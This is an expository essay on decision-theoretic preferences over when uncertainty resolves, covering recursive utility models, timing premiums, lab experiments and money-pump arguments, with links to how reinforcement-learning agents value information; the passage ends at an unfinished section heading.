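# Preferences over when uncertainty resolves and the information-seeking drives of AI agents

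## Learning early, learning usefully, and why expected reward ignores the first

Decision theory studies how agents rank uncertain prospects, and one of its subjects is when uncertainty resolves. Uncertainty resolves when an agent learns which of several possible outcomes will occur, and this can happen well before the outcome itself. Since the 1970s, economists have asked whether an agent's ranking should depend on when the news arrives as well as on the outcomes and their probabilities. The question also applies to AI agents, because developers train them on numerical objectives, and the form of the objective determines whether early news scores higher than late news, lower, or the same.

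In a simple example, a fair coin toss decides whether a person receives 100 or nothing in two days. Someone tosses the coin either today, in front of the recipient, or in two days, just before paying. The recipient cannot use the news to spend, borrow, insure or plan. The possible payments, their odds and the payment date are the same either way. A recipient who still prefers the toss today has a timing preference for early resolution, and one who prefers to wait has a timing preference for late resolution. The timing premium is the most a recipient would give up to get the preferred toss date.

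Now suppose a shop also has an offer that is open only tomorrow. Accepting it gains the recipient 30 if the payment later arrives and costs 50 in overdraft charges if it does not. With the late toss, accepting is worth ½ × 30 − ½ × 50 = −10 on average, so a recipient who goes by averages declines and expects 50 overall. With the toss today, the same recipient accepts after heads, declines after tails, and expects 50 + ½ × 30 = 65. The extra 15 comes entirely from a better choice. Economists call this kind of useful information instrumental, and even a recipient with no feelings about waiting would pay for it.

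Ergin and Sarver (2012), in *Hidden Actions and Preferences for Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, illustrate the contrast with an employee who may receive a promotion, with a large raise, several years from now. If the employee can borrow or draw on savings, learning the decision today allows higher spending today. Without savings or credit, the news does not change what the employee can buy, so any remaining wish to know is a timing preference. Ergin and Sarver add that the employee may also act on the news in a way that an outside observer does not see, in which case the observer cannot distinguish useful information from a timing preference. Anyone who studies an AI agent only through its visible behaviour faces the same difficulty.

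People seem to differ in whether they want early news they can't use. *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution* (Chew and Epstein, 1989) describes a PhD student about to leave for a month's paid holiday, who can learn an exam grade before leaving or after returning. Some people would want to know before leaving, some would rather wait, and others would not mind either way. The reasons may be emotional. *Living with Risk* (Epstein, 2008) models anxiety, which makes people want a risk to be over, and savouring, which makes an undrawn lottery ticket pleasant to hold. For an AI agent, "preference" means only that the agent's objective gives one version of the coin toss a higher value than the other, which requires no such feelings.

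### Describing a gamble and its dates

A gamble is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. An expected-utility agent ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average utility, and the curvature of its utility function determines its attitude to risk. A concave function, such as the square root, flattens as it rises, so a gain adds less utility than an equal loss takes away. A convex function, such as the square, steepens as it rises, so the reverse is true.

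The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent values as much as the gamble. For the coin, an agent with square-root utility has an average utility of ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. Since √25 is also 5, the certainty equivalent is 25, below the average payment of 50. With straight-line utility the certainty equivalent is 50, and with squared utility it is about 71.

A temporal lottery specifies when uncertainty resolves, as well as the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, draws such lotteries as trees. In one pair of trees, the agent consumes 1 unit now, 5 units in the next period, and either 10 or 0 in the last. One tree splits before the middle period, so the agent already knows the last amount when consuming the 5 units. The other splits after the middle period,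 so the agent doesn't know it yet. The joint probabilities of the three amounts are the same for both trees, so they don't capture this difference. Chew and Epstein observe that economists often implicitly assume indifference to timing by describing lotteries this way.

A fair test of timing has to hold those joint probabilities fixed. Skiadas (1998), in *Recursive utility and preferences for information*, discusses three ten-year lotteries. In one of them, a daily coin toss decides whether the holder receives $100 that day. Tossing all of these coins today, while keeping the original payment dates, lets the holder learn the results earlier but changes nothing else. Replacing them with one toss that decides every payment also reveals the results earlier, but the holder then receives either all of the payments or none, which most people would call riskier. Someone who prefers the daily tosses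 to the single toss may be avoiding risk, early news, or both.

Kreps and Porteus (1978) gave the first axiomatic treatment of choice between temporal lotteries in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*. They showed that an agent can consistently distinguish gambles by when they resolve, though no single utility function over the payments can represent its choices. Their formula, which applies a curved function at every step, now underlies a good deal of work in finance and macroeconomics. Some of this work assumes a preference for early resolution, and some assumes a preference for late resolution. *Continuous-Time Heterogeneous Agent Models with Recursive Utility and Preference for Late Resolution* (2026), for example, treats agents who favour late resolution and leaves those who favour early resolution to future work.

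### Why expected return is neutral to timing

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and reward, and developers now use it on language models as well as on robots and game players. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard vocabulary. An agent acts in an environment step by step. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action. The reward is a number that scores each step. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, in which the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay:

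G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value function gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. Agents are usually trained to maximise expected return, which makes them expected-utility maximisers whose utility is the return.

Discounting does make such an agent prefer earlier rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. But the discount depends only on when the reward arrives, not on when the agent learns what it will be.

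The agent is also indifferent to when the news arrives. For the two-day coin, this follows in two lines from the published definitions of return and value. Let E[G] be the expected return the agent computes today, before any toss.

Toss in two days: value today = E[G]

Toss today: value today = ½ × E[G | heads] + ½ × E[G | tails] = E[G]

The last step uses the law of total expectation, which states that the overall average equals the probability-weighted average of the conditional averages. With one step per day and γ = 0.9, a payment two days away counts for 0.9² = 0.81 of its face value. The late toss is worth 0.81 × 50 = 40.5, and the early toss is worth ½ × 81 + ½ × 0, which is also 40.5.

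The two versions do differ along the way, as the agent's value on each day shows:

| | Before any toss | Later today | Tomorrow | At payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss today | 40.5 | 81 or 0 | 90 or 0 | 100 or 0 |
| Toss in two days | 40.5 | 40.5 | 45 | 100 or 0 |

Early news makes the value function jump sooner, but the average in every column is the same for both versions. This also holds when news arrives in pieces over many steps instead of from a single toss. The agent only adds rewards, multiplies by γ and takes averages, so the pieces always combine into the same starting value.

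Risk aversion alone does not change the result. An agent with square-root utility over the final payment has an expected utility of 5 with the late toss. With the early toss, its utility will be 10 after heads and 0 after tails, which also averages 5, so the certainty equivalent is 25 in both cases. Epstein makes the general point that standard expected-utility maximisers care how risky a prospect is but not when the risk resolves. Many economists consider this a weakness of the standard model as a description of people. *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) quotes the economist John Rust's remark that human decision-makers "seem to have definite preferences" about when uncertainty resolves.

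The proof of neutrality requires that the payments, their odds and their dates be the same in both versions, and that the news not change any action. The reward must also come from the payments alone, a condition that is easier to overlook. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories, where a history is the full sequence of an agent's observations and actions. Under that definition, the early and late tosses produce different histories because the agent sees the coin at different steps. A designer could attach a reward to seeing the coin, and the agent would then favour one date while still maximising expected reward.

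Chew and Epstein prove a result in the opposite direction. They start from an agent whose preferences are continuous and consistent over time, meaning that it never comes to regret an earlier plan. If this agent is also indifferent to when uncertainty resolves, it must maximise expected utility in every period, and so must satisfy the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues illustrate the axiom with someone who prefers an apple to a banana. That person should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same flip with a banana in place of the apple. They show that independence is one of five axioms under which a goal amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward. An objective that departs from expected utility therefore has to give up consistency over time, indifference to timing, or continuity, and few designers would want to lose continuity.

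### Indifferent to the date, eager for the use

A reward-maximising agent can still be curious. In the version of the example with the shop's offer, it would pay up to 15 to have the toss today (leaving discounting aside). Free information that it can ignore never lowers its expected return, and often raises it. It may run tests, ask questions and try unfamiliar actions, all because what it learns improves its later choices.

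*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) looked for this behaviour in agents trained with no reward for exploring. One agent was a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned to choose among three slot machines with unknown odds. The odds stayed fixed for a block of episodes and then changed. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is play with knowledge of the odds, the agent scored 0.70 when blocks lasted 30 episodes on average. Thompson sampling, a standard method with exploration built in, scored 0.61. The agent's score fell to 0.04 when the odds changed after every episode, and to about zero when its memory was cut from 1,024 tokens to 32.

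This pattern fits the idea that the information was useful, since the benefit disappeared when the agent had no later choice to improve or could not remember what it had learned. It is weaker evidence about what the agent was seeking, because Rentschler and Roberts measured exploration mainly through reward. If the odds change after every episode, even an agent that explores constantly cannot score well.

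Rentschler and Roberts also trained some agents to give no weight to any episode after the current one. In the slot-machine task, these agents still explored and lost no appreciable reward. In a harder task, finding a path across a grid with holes in it, they scored 0.41, compared with 0.67 for agents that did give weight to later episodes. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the trained model picks its actions almost at random when it has little experience, and less randomly as it gains more. An agent can therefore explore even if its objective puts no value on what it will learn. The proof of neutrality applies to objectives, and a trained network may behave in ways that its objective does not explain.

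Two questions follow for AI agents. First, which of the objectives that developers use in training make an agent care when it learns something, and do they favor learning earlier or later? Second, what do a timing preference and the ordinary usefulness of information each imply for how an agent gathers information and responds to human oversight? Little published work connects the economics to the training methods, so many of the answers have to be worked out from the published formulas. The coin example is a reasonable guide to the oversight cases, because an agent that has asked a person for approval also faces an uncertain answer and a date on which it will learn that answer, and it may or may not be able to do anything useful with the news in the meantime.

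## The recursive formula that creates a timing preference

A recursive agent adds and discounts rewards as an expected-return agent does, but at every step it replaces the average with a certainty equivalent. This change alone can make the agent prefer to receive news earlier or later, even when the news is useless to it.

### Objects and axioms

Kreps and Porteus build temporal lotteries backwards from the last date, when the agent receives only a payoff. One step earlier, it receives a payoff and faces a gamble over last-date payoffs. One step before that, it receives a payoff and faces a gamble over such pairs of payoff and gamble, and so on back to the present. A coin that lands at step 1 is therefore a gamble between two settled futures, while a coin that lands at step 2 belongs to a single future that still contains a gamble. Because these are different objects, the agent can rank one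 above the other.

Most of the axioms are familiar from expected utility. The agent can compare any two temporal lotteries, and small changes in the odds cause no jumps in its ranking. Its preferences are also consistent over time. If it will prefer gamble A to gamble B tomorrow, then today it must prefer a coin toss between A and a third gamble C to the same toss between B and C. The independence axiom holds among gambles that resolve at the same date.

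Expected utility needs one more assumption, which Kreps and Porteus leave out: that a toss at one date is interchangeable with the same toss at a later date. Without it, the agent's utility U today depends on today's payoff c and on the expected utility of tomorrow, but the dependence need not be a straight line:

U = W(c, E[U′])

The function W, called the aggregator, increases in both arguments. *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) extended the theory from fixed lotteries to strategies in sequential decision problems, so it also covers agents that make choices along the way.

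Applied work often uses a different form of the same idea:

V = u + γ φ⁻¹(E[φ(V′)])

Here u is the utility of today's payoff, V′ is next step's value, γ is the discount factor and φ is the increasing risk function. The agent applies φ to each possible value of V′, averages the results, and converts the average back with φ⁻¹. This gives the certainty equivalent of V′, which the agent discounts and adds to today's utility. Strzalecki (2013), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion*, shows how to move between the two forms. Setting U = φ(V) turns the aggregator into W(c, d) = φ(u(c) + γφ⁻¹(d)). If φ is a straight line, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel, leaving V = u + γE[V′], the ordinary value function of reinforcement learning.

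### A gamble between 0 and 12

Let γ = 1, so there is no discounting, and let φ(x) = √x. The agent receives utility 0 now, 4 at the next step, and then either 0 or 12, decided by a fair coin flip. The flip happens either just before the 4 arrives or just after.

With early news, the agent will know at the next step whether its remaining total is 4 + 12 = 16 or 4 + 0 = 4. Its value today is

(½√16 + ½√4)² = 3² = 9

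With late news, the agent at the next step still faces 0 or 12, and the certainty equivalent of that gamble is (½√12 + ½√0)² = 3. Adding the 4 gives

4 + 3 = 7

Seen from today, this 7 is certain, so the value today is also 7. The agent would give up 2 units of utility now to have the coin land early, and that is its timing premium. The same two calculations for other risk functions give:

| φ(x) | Early news | Late news | Preferred timing |
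|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 9 | 7 | early, by 2 |
| x | 10 | 10 | neither |
| x² | √136 ≈ 11.66 | 4 + √72 ≈ 12.49 | late, by about 0.82 |

The difference arises because the sure 4 is included in the outcomes of the early toss but not the late one. An early toss decides between 16 and 4, and a late toss decides between 12 and 0. The gap is 12 in both cases, but the early toss involves larger amounts, where the square root curve bends less. The agent therefore values the early gamble at 9, only 1 below its average of 10, and the late gamble at 3, which is 3 below its average of 6.

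With φ(x) = x², the agent likes risk and values a gamble above its average. This bonus also shrinks as the average rises. It is 2.49 for the late toss and 1.66 for the early one, so the agent prefers late news.

The timing preference depends on applying φ at every step, which makes the objective nested. A static objective would apply the square root once, to the total for the whole episode, so it would give both versions a value of 9.

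### The curvature test

A general test replaces the particular numbers. Let z be the uncertain value at the last step and y the sure utility just before it. At the next step, the two versions have these certainty equivalents:

Early: φ⁻¹(E[φ(y + γz)])

Late: y + γφ⁻¹(E[φ(z)])

We define a shifted risk function, φ_y(z) = φ(y + γz), then subtract y from both expressions and divide by γ. The early expression becomes φ_y⁻¹(E[φ_y(z)]), the certainty equivalent of z under φ_y, and the late expression becomes φ⁻¹(E[φ(z)]), the certainty equivalent of z under φ. The agent therefore prefers early news for every such gamble exactly when φ_y never gives a lower certainty equivalent than φ.

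A standard result of Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt says when this happens. They measure the bend of a risk function by its absolute risk aversion, A = −φ″/φ′, and the function with the lower A at every point gives the higher certainty equivalents. By the chain rule, φ_y has slope γφ′(y + γz) and second derivative γ²φ″(y + γz), so its absolute risk aversion is γA(y + γz). Early resolution is at least as good in every case when

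γA(y + γz) ≤ A(z) for all y and z

and late resolution is at least as good when the inequality always runs the other way. Strzalecki introduced this condition in work on agents that do not know the probabilities. Lu and colleagues derive it from a pair of early and late lotteries, much as here, and Stanca gives a proof for known probabilities.

The square root has A(z) = 1/(2z), which falls as z rises, so it passes the test for early news. The square has A(z) = −1/z, which rises towards zero, and with γ = 1 the inequality reverses. Chew and Epstein describe the same property in terms of the aggregator W. An agent prefers early resolution when W is convex in its second argument and late resolution when W is concave in it. In the square-root example, W is √(4 + d²), which is convex in d.

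In the test, the discount factor multiplies A because early news makes the agent evaluate the gamble at an earlier date, when discounting has shrunk the gap between good and bad outcomes. The factor also appears inside A because the level at which the agent evaluates the gamble depends on both discounting and the sure utility y.

### Why risk aversion does not settle the direction

An agent's attitude to risk does not by itself determine when it wants news, although the examples so far might suggest that risk-averse agents want it early and risk-seeking agents want it late. The test compares the bend of φ at two different points, and a function can be concave everywhere and still bend more sharply at higher values.

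One such function is φ(x) = 40x − x², which rises and flattens as x goes from 0 to 20. Applying the recursive formula to the same gamble with γ = 1 gives about 8.34 for early news and about 8.77 for late news. Both are below the average of 10, so the agent is risk-averse, and yet it prefers to wait. Its absolute risk aversion is 1/(20 − x), and putting this into the curvature test reduces the condition for early news to

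y ≤ 20(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, this agent prefers early news when the sure utility in between is below 2, and late news when it is above 2. A payment unrelated to the coin can therefore reverse the preference. Stanca shows that an agent can avoid this reversal and prefer early news at every discount factor only if its absolute risk aversion never rises. This follows because the test reduces to A(y + z) ≤ A(z) when γ = 1.

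Risk aversion over payoffs can also come from the agent's utility function u, which converts payoffs into utility and may be concave too. Suppose u is proportional to the fourth root of consumption and φ is the square function. Their composition is proportional to the square root of consumption, so the agent is averse to gambles over consumption even though its φ is convex. With γ = 1, it prefers late news. An observer who measured only its attitude to one-off gambles over consumption would wrongly infer that it prefers early news.

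### The Epstein–Zin family

The most widely used version of the formula makes the separate roles of u and φ explicit. *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns* (Epstein and Zin, 1989) develops a class of recursive preferences that separates an agent's attitude to risk from its willingness to move consumption between dates. Economists measure that willingness by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. If the return on saving rises by one percentage point, an agent with an elasticity of 2 plans for its consumption to grow about two percentage points faster, and an agent with an elasticity of ½ plans for about half a point faster. An agent with a low elasticity wants its consumption to stay smooth over time.

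In the notation Stanca uses, the two functions are

u(c) = c^ρ/ρ and φ(x) = (1/α)(ρx)^(α/ρ)

The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), and 1 − α is relative risk aversion, which measures aversion to gambles over a percentage of consumption. Differentiating φ gives A(z) = (ρ − α)/(ρz), so the curvature test becomes

(ρ − α)/(ρz + ρy/γ) ≤ (ρ − α)/(ρz)

Both ρz and ρy are positive, so the denominator on the left is larger. The inequality therefore holds exactly when α ≤ ρ, or equivalently when 1 − α ≥ 1 − ρ. The agent prefers early resolution when its relative risk aversion exceeds the inverse of its elasticity of intertemporal substitution, and late resolution when its risk aversion is lower than that inverse.

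Ordinary expected utility uses a single curve for both attitudes, which forces the two quantities to be equal and makes φ a straight line, so the agent is always indifferent to when uncertainty resolves. A typical calibration in finance has an elasticity of 1.5 and relative risk aversion of 10. Since 10 is far above 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67, the agent strongly prefers early news. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki argue that economists should check the size of the implied premium when they choose parameters.

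The separation is therefore incomplete, because a modeller can set risk aversion and the elasticity independently, but those two choices then fix the timing preference. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, explain that standard models cannot in general combine consistency over time, separate attitudes to risk and time, and indifference to timing. They study an alternative that gives up consistency over time. It first takes the certainty equivalent of each date's consumption as seen from today, then discounts and adds these values. If we treat the utilities in the 0-or-12 gamble as amounts consumed and use the square root for risk, this method gives 0 + 4 + 3 = 7 for both early and late news.

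Kubler and colleagues also find conditions under which the alternative becomes consistent. In a saving and investment problem with the standard power functions for both attitudes, it is consistent when the certainty equivalent of the portfolio's return at each date does not depend on earlier events. Although only one of the two kinds of agent would pay for early news, they then save and invest identically, because these problems never include the early-resolution lotteries on which they disagree. So matching behaviour on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that two agents share a timing preference.

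### The Hansen–Sargent family

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent use an exponential risk function:

φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ), with θ > 0

A smaller θ means more risk aversion. The certainty equivalent is −θ log E[exp(−V′/θ)], which equals (1/κ) log E[exp(κV′)] with risk coefficient κ = −1/θ. The same exponential appears in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning.

Absolute risk aversion is 1/θ at every level, so the curvature test reduces to γ/θ ≤ 1/θ, which always holds, and holds strictly when γ is below 1. On the 0-or-12 gamble with θ = 4 and γ = 1, early and late news are both worth about 6.58, because adding a sure 4 does not change how the agent treats the risk. With γ = 0.9, early news is worth 5.86 and late news 5.69. This preference comes entirely from discounting. If the coin lands early, the agent evaluates a gap of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, but if it lands late, the agent evaluates the full gap of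 12 and then discounts the result.

The exponential can also be interpreted as mistrust, because the agent behaves as if its probabilities might be wrong. It considers alternative sets of probabilities and calculates the expected value under each. To each expected value it adds a penalty of θ times the relative entropy, which measures how far the alternative departs from the original probabilities. It then uses the lowest total as its valuation. A small θ reduces the penalty for large departures, so the agent plans for worse cases.

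Whether mistrust creates a timing preference depends on its form. Strzalecki compares recursive models in which the agent dislikes not knowing the probabilities, with ordinary discounting and the same kind of uncertainty at each step. Of these, only maxmin expected utility makes the agent indifferent to timing, so the entropy penalty combined with discounting does create a preference. Under maxmin expected utility, the agent has a fixed set of possible probabilities and uses the worst of them. If the chance of the 12 lies between ¼ and ¾, for example, the agent uses ¼. With γ = 1, early news is then worth ¼ × 16 + ¾ × 4 = 7, and late news is worth 4 + ¼ × 12 = 7.

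### One coin for every period, or a fresh coin each time

In all of these gambles, only one payment was uncertain. When several are uncertain, as in Skiadas's lottery with daily coin tosses, deciding them all with a single toss reveals the payments earlier but also makes them depend on the same result. Separate tosses provide a hedge, because a good result in one period may follow a bad one. Stanca studies this trade-off between early information and hedging.

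A small case separates the two effects. The agent receives nothing now, then 0 or 12 at each of two steps, with γ = 1. In addition to the two lotteries above, suppose it could have two separate coins, one for each payment, that both land before the first payment. The recursive formula gives these values:

| | φ(x) = √x | φ(x) = x | φ(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin settles both payments | 6.00 | 12 | 16.97 |
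| A fresh coin before each payment | 7.85 | 12 | 15.68 |
| Two separate coins, both landing before the first payment | 8.74 | 12 | 14.70 |

The last two rows have the same joint probabilities, so they differ only in timing. Early news adds 0.89 for the square-root agent. In the first and last rows, everything resolves before the first payment, so they differ only in correlation, which subtracts 2.74 for this agent. It therefore prefers fresh coins to the single coin, even though it likes early news, which the single coin provides. The agent with φ(x) = x² prefers the single coin, even though it likes late news.

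Stanca proves a general version for agents that prefer early news at every discount factor. Such an agent dislikes added correlation between periods exactly when φ is concave and its relative risk aversion, zA(z), never falls as z rises. In that setting, where utility can take any positive value, the second condition already follows from the curvature test. As y shrinks towards 0, the test becomes γA(γz) ≤ A(z). Multiplying both sides by z shows that relative risk aversion at γz is no higher than at z, for every γ. So a risk-averse agent that wants early news at every discount factor prefers hedging across periods to added correlation.

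To measure this aversion, Stanca defines a persistence premium, the share of consumption an agent would give up to remove all persistence from its risks. In a standard model of long-run economic growth with Epstein–Zin preferences, the premium is about 30% when relative risk aversion is 7.5 and about 40% when it is 10. Stanca considers these figures implausibly high because the persistent part of growth in that model is small.

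For a given elasticity, raising risk aversion in the Epstein–Zin family also strengthens the preference for early news. Stanca proposes adding a constant b inside the power function that defines φ. Setting b = 0 gives the Epstein–Zin form. If b is positive, φ approaches the Hansen–Sargent exponential with θ = b as the exponent falls without limit. Under that exponential, the timing preference almost disappears when γ is close to 1. Choosing b and the exponent together lets a modeller raise an agent's risk aversion without strengthening its preference for early news as much.

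## How large these preferences are and whether they are rational

In the 0-or-12 gamble, the square-root agent would give up 2 units, out of an average of 10, to have the coin land one step sooner. Modellers in finance often choose their parameters without calculating the premium for early resolution that those parameters imply. *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki, 2014) calculates this premium.

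### What the finance models imply

In their thought experiment, a person's consumption grows at an uncertain rate, and the person learns each month's amount only when the month arrives. Someone offers to reveal the whole future path next month in return for a fixed share of the person's consumption now and in every later month. The person cannot act on the news, because the amounts are consumption, not income. The timing premium is the largest share the person would give up.

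The numbers come from the long-run risk model of Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron, which economists use to explain why shares earn so much more than safe bonds. The monthly discount factor is 0.998, and the ordinary monthly shock to consumption has a standard deviation of 0.78%. Growth also has a slow-moving component. Its shocks are only 0.044 times as large, but 97.9% of each one carries over into the next month. Epstein and colleagues obtain these premiums:

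| Relative risk aversion | Elasticity 1, constant volatility | Elasticity 1.5, constant volatility | Elasticity 1.5, changing volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 20% | 23% | 24% |
| 10 | 27% | 29% | 31% |

When the elasticity is 1 and volatility is constant, the premium has an exact formula. Write α for 1 minus relative risk aversion, σ for the size of the ordinary shock, s for the relative size of the slow-moving shock and a for the share of it that carries over:

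premium = 1 − exp[ (α/2) × γ²σ²/(1 − γ²) × (1 + s²γ²/(1 − γa)²) ]

With risk aversion of 10, the last bracket is about 4.66 and the premium is 27%. Without the slow-moving component, the bracket is 1 and the premium is about 7%. Most of the premium therefore comes from small shocks that last a long time. Models of rare economic disasters give similar results. In one model, the probability of disaster drifts slowly and the premium is 42%, even though relative risk aversion is only 3. Removing the drift lowers the premium to 22%.

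Epstein and colleagues find premiums of 20% or more implausible. They ask why anyone should give up a quarter of lifetime consumption "just to know earlier, when I can't even use that information". They acknowledge that this is introspection and that others may disagree. But they also argue against the most natural defence, which is that early news relieves anxiety. Anxiety should weigh more heavily the longer a person has to live with a risk, so willingness to bear the same risk would change as its date approached. Recursive utility rules out this form of inconsistency over time.

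A modeller can shrink the premium by setting the elasticity close to the inverse of risk aversion. If consumption growth has no persistence, the premium rounds to 0.0 for an agent with risk aversion of 5 and an elasticity of 0.2. In the long-run risk model, however, an elasticity below 1 makes the risk-free interest rate too high or too volatile. Andreasen and Jørgensen (2020) built a version of Epstein–Zin preferences that lets the modeller set the timing attitude separately. They concluded that Epstein–Zin preferences explain asset prices because they introduce a strong timing attitude, not because they separate risk aversion from the elasticity. If so, much of the models' success depends on the strong timing attitude, which is the feature Epstein and colleagues find hardest to believe.

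Asset prices also give some evidence that investors prefer early resolution. *Implied Volatility Duration* (2021) ranks stocks by how late their uncertainty resolves and finds that investors demand more than 5% a year in extra return for late resolution. *Identifying Preference for Early Resolution from Asset Prices* finds support for the same preference in the prices of stock-index options before US interest-rate announcements. Neither result isolates a preference for information that investors cannot use, since they can usually act on what they learn about a stock or an interest rate.

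### What people pay in experiments

Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017), in *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, tried to remove that confusion by paying people in leisure. Their 61 participants, mostly students in Berlin, came to a laboratory three times, with a week between the first two visits and four weeks between the last two. On each later visit they spent 90 minutes either watching YouTube or dragging sliders to set positions on a screen, a task chosen to be dull. The experimenters divided the 90 minutes into 180 half-minute units.

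The choice had the same structure as the 0-or-12 gamble, with a sure amount followed by a coin toss. The coin determined whether a participant got 170 or 10 units of YouTube on the third visit. Under the early option, the participant tossed the coin at the end of the first visit and got 100 units on the second. Under the late option, the participant tossed it at the start of the third visit and got between 30 and 170 units on the second, depending on the question. A participant who would wait only if the late option offered at least 120 units was willing to give up 20 units to learn the result early. Expected leisure under the early option was 190 units, so that is a premium of about 10.5%.

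The average premium was 4.52% and the median was zero. About 59% of participants had premiums below 2%, 15% had premiums above 10%, and nobody strongly preferred late news. Meissner and Pfeiffer regard their figures as an upper bound, because knowing one's workload five weeks ahead might have some practical use.

They also tested the recursive formula. They used separate choices to estimate each participant's risk aversion, discounting and willingness to shift leisure between dates, then calculated the premium that Epstein–Zin utility predicts from these estimates. The predicted premiums did not correlate significantly with the actual ones. The published article, *Measuring preferences over the temporal resolution of consumption uncertainty* (2022), reports an average premium of around 5% and a negative correlation. According to Kubler and colleagues, roughly 40% of the participants in the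 published study were indifferent to timing, a smaller share than in the draft.

These results are stronger evidence against the formula's predictions than against the premiums in the finance models. The premium depends on the size and persistence of the risk, and the stakes here, five weeks and a few hours of leisure, are very small compared with a lifetime of consumption. The correlation test avoids this problem because it compares predicted and actual premiums for the same small gamble.

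How the gamble is described may matter too. Nielsen (2020), in *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, offered laboratory participants news they could not use, in two forms. One was a compound lottery, a chain of chance draws that had yet to take place. The other was an information structure, a set of signals about a result. According to an abstract for Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Social Sciences Seminar*, chance had already settled that result. Participants preferred late resolution with the compound lottery and early resolution with the information structure. They paid to get information in one treatment and to avoid it in the other.

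A Kreps–Porteus agent could not behave this way if the dates and probabilities matched, because the two descriptions would be the same temporal lottery. But the reversal may not be robust. Diecidue, Langer and colleagues ran three further experiments in *Timing and skewness of information revelation*. The first ruled out the explanation that people treat a settled result differently from an open one. In the third, participants preferred early information under both descriptions.

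### Which rule a recursive agent breaks

People may not follow the recursive formula, but an agent could still be built to follow it, and whether that agent would be irrational is a separate question. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson set out the usual argument against unusual attitudes to risk in terms of two assumptions. Consequentialism requires a choice at any moment to depend only on what could still happen. Reduction requires an agent to rank plans only by the outcome each plan produces for each way the uncertainty could resolve. An agent that accepts both assumptions but violates the independence axiom, or a closely related axiom, will sometimes make a plan and then abandon it.

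The Kreps–Porteus agent satisfies most of these conditions. Its preferences satisfy independence at each date and are consistent over time, and its formula depends only on today's payoff and the future, as Consequentialism requires. It violates Reduction because it values the early toss at 9 and the late one at 7, although both lead to the same payments.

Whether this failure matters depends on which other rules an agent could keep by avoiding it. The conflict that Kubler and colleagues describe leaves these options:

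| | Consistent over time | Neutral to timing | Separate attitudes to risk and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive expected utility | yes | yes | no |
| Kreps–Porteus, including Epstein–Zin | yes | not in general | only in part |
| The alternative of Kubler and colleagues | not in general | yes | yes |

Coherence in this sense is a property of a set of rules. Anyone who argues that a rational agent must satisfy Reduction has to explain why another rule should be dropped instead.

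### Whether a seller can exploit the preference

A common reason for insisting on a rule is that an agent who breaks it can be caught in a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leave it worse off by its own standards. A seller could charge the square-root agent 1.9 for an early toss, but the agent would then hold something it values at 7.1 instead of something it valued at 7, and it would not pay to change back. The recursive formula increases in every later value, so a trade that improves the agent's position at any later point also raises its value today, and no series of such trades can leave it worse off than when it began.

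The timing-neutral alternative does not have this protection. Suppose a coin lands at the next step. The agent consumes 4 at that step whatever happens, and at the step after it consumes 16 if the coin showed heads and 0 if it showed tails. After tails, it may swap 2 units of the 4 for 1 unit a step later. As before, treat the amounts as utilities, ignore discounting and use the square root for risk. The method takes the certainty equivalent of each date's consumption and adds them:

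Plan to refuse the swap: 4 + (½√16 + ½√0)² = 4 + 4 = 8

Plan to accept it after tails: (½√4 + ½√2)² + (½√16 + ½√1)² ≈ 2.91 + 6.25 = 9.16

Today the agent plans to accept the swap. But after tails comes up, accepting gives 2 + 1 = 3 and refusing gives 4, so it refuses. A seller can charge it 1 today for a contract that commits it to the swap, then charge 0.9 after tails to cancel the contract. The agent ends up with the consumption it would have had without the contract, minus both fees. It could avoid the trap by foreseeing its change of mind, but then it would have to give up the plan it likes best today. The recursive agent refuses the swap both before and after the toss, because 4 is more than 3.

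Kubler and colleagues reply that this inconsistency often reduces welfare only slightly in practice. In a saving and investment problem with relative risk aversion of 10, they estimate a welfare loss of about 4% when the elasticity is 1.5, about 1% when it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and less at lower elasticities. They caution against comparing these figures directly with the 20–30% timing premiums, which come from different models of risk. When consumption growth is independent from one period to the next, their alternative is consistent and produces exactly the same asset returns as Epstein–Zin utility, with no timing premium.

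The recursive agent pays for something that leaves its average payoff no higher, which a critic might object to, but people who buy insurance do the same. If someone replaced the coin toss in the 0-or-12 gamble with its average payoff, the square-root agent would value the result at 10. It would therefore pay 3 to avoid the late gamble altogether, and 2 of that 3 is for avoiding the lateness. Insurance, however, changes what the buyer finally receives, whereas an early toss changes only what the buyer knows in the meantime. The dispute over rationality is about whether that difference in knowledge can matter.

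### Reasons to care about the interval

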